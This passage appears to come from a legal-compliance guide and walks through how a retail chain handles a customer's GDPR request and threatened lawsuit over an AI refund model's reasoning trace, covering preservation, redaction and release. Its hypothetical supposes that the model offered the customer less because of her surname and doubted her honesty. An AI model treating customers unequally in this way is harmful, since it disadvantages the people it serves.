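Suppose Whitlock lives in the EU. On 20 December 2026, she writes to the chain to ask for all the data it holds about her, and says she may sue it for offering her less because of her surname. The model's reasoning about her refund is due for deletion on 31 December.

1. **Identify the request.** Her letter is both a GDPR request, with a deadline of 20 January, and a warning of a lawsuit. Staff confirm that the writer is Whitlock before they send her anything. They then list every place that might hold her reasoning, including the reasoning store, error reports, monitor alerts and the provider's systems.
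2. **Preserve the evidence the same day.** The chain puts a hold on her trace, the conversation, the action record and the developer instructions. It also needs records of comparable customers, since her claim is about unequal treatment. Telling staff not to delete anything isn't enough if software keeps deleting on schedule, as K&L Gates' *Preserving AI-Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) points out. If the provider is about to retire the model, the chain should run its comparison tests now.
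3. **Review the original.** A lawyer and an engineer read the trace together, so that nobody mistakes an abandoned idea for the final reason. The trace itself is unlikely to be privileged, because no lawyer took part in the conversation. The lawyer should not paste it into a public chatbot for a summary. Courts disagree about when such exchanges are privileged, according to Spencer Fane's *Prompts and Production*, so the summary might become evidence too.
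4. **Redact a copy.** The chain keeps the original unchanged and records the reason for each removal. K&L Gates' *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?* (2026) warns against editing or selectively copying AI data in ways that alter its context. Deleting "Can't tell from this" after "Is she trying it on?" would do exactly that.
5. **Release the copy or object.** The chain sends the copy through a secure channel, with a note that the text is a model's working notes and may not show why it made the offer. If it withholds anything, it says so and gives the reason.

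The right redactions depend on who is asking.

| Passage in the trace | In reply to her GDPR request | In a lawsuit over her surname |
|---|---|---|
| Her name, address and order | Release | Produce |
| "Two damage claims already this year" | Release | Produce |
| "Is she trying it on? Can't tell from this." | Release, since it is an opinion about her | Produce, since embarrassment is no ground for refusal |
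| The 25% ceiling | Usually remove, since it is not data about her | Produce under a protective order, since it bears on how the chain treated her |
| Another customer's details, if there are any | Remove | Replace with a code |

A regulator's request can follow the same steps, but under the AI Act, an inaccurate reply to a formal request can itself lead to a fine. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises model providers to decide in advance who is responsible for such requests, when to escalate them, and who checks the reply for accuracy and legal problems. The companies in the chain would do well to make the same arrangements.

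An objection is more likely to succeed if it comes with an alternative. Suppose Whitlock's lawyers demand every refund trace from the past 30 days. The chain has about 1.5 million, and checking them for other customers' details would take 125,000 hours at five minutes each. The chain could instead offer the action records, which show whether customers with similar damage received different offers. If the lawyers still need reasoning, the chain could offer 2,000 traces from comparable cases, which would take about 167 hours to check. It should choose them at random, because the OpenAI orders suggest that a judge may not let a company search its own logs and decide which ones matter.
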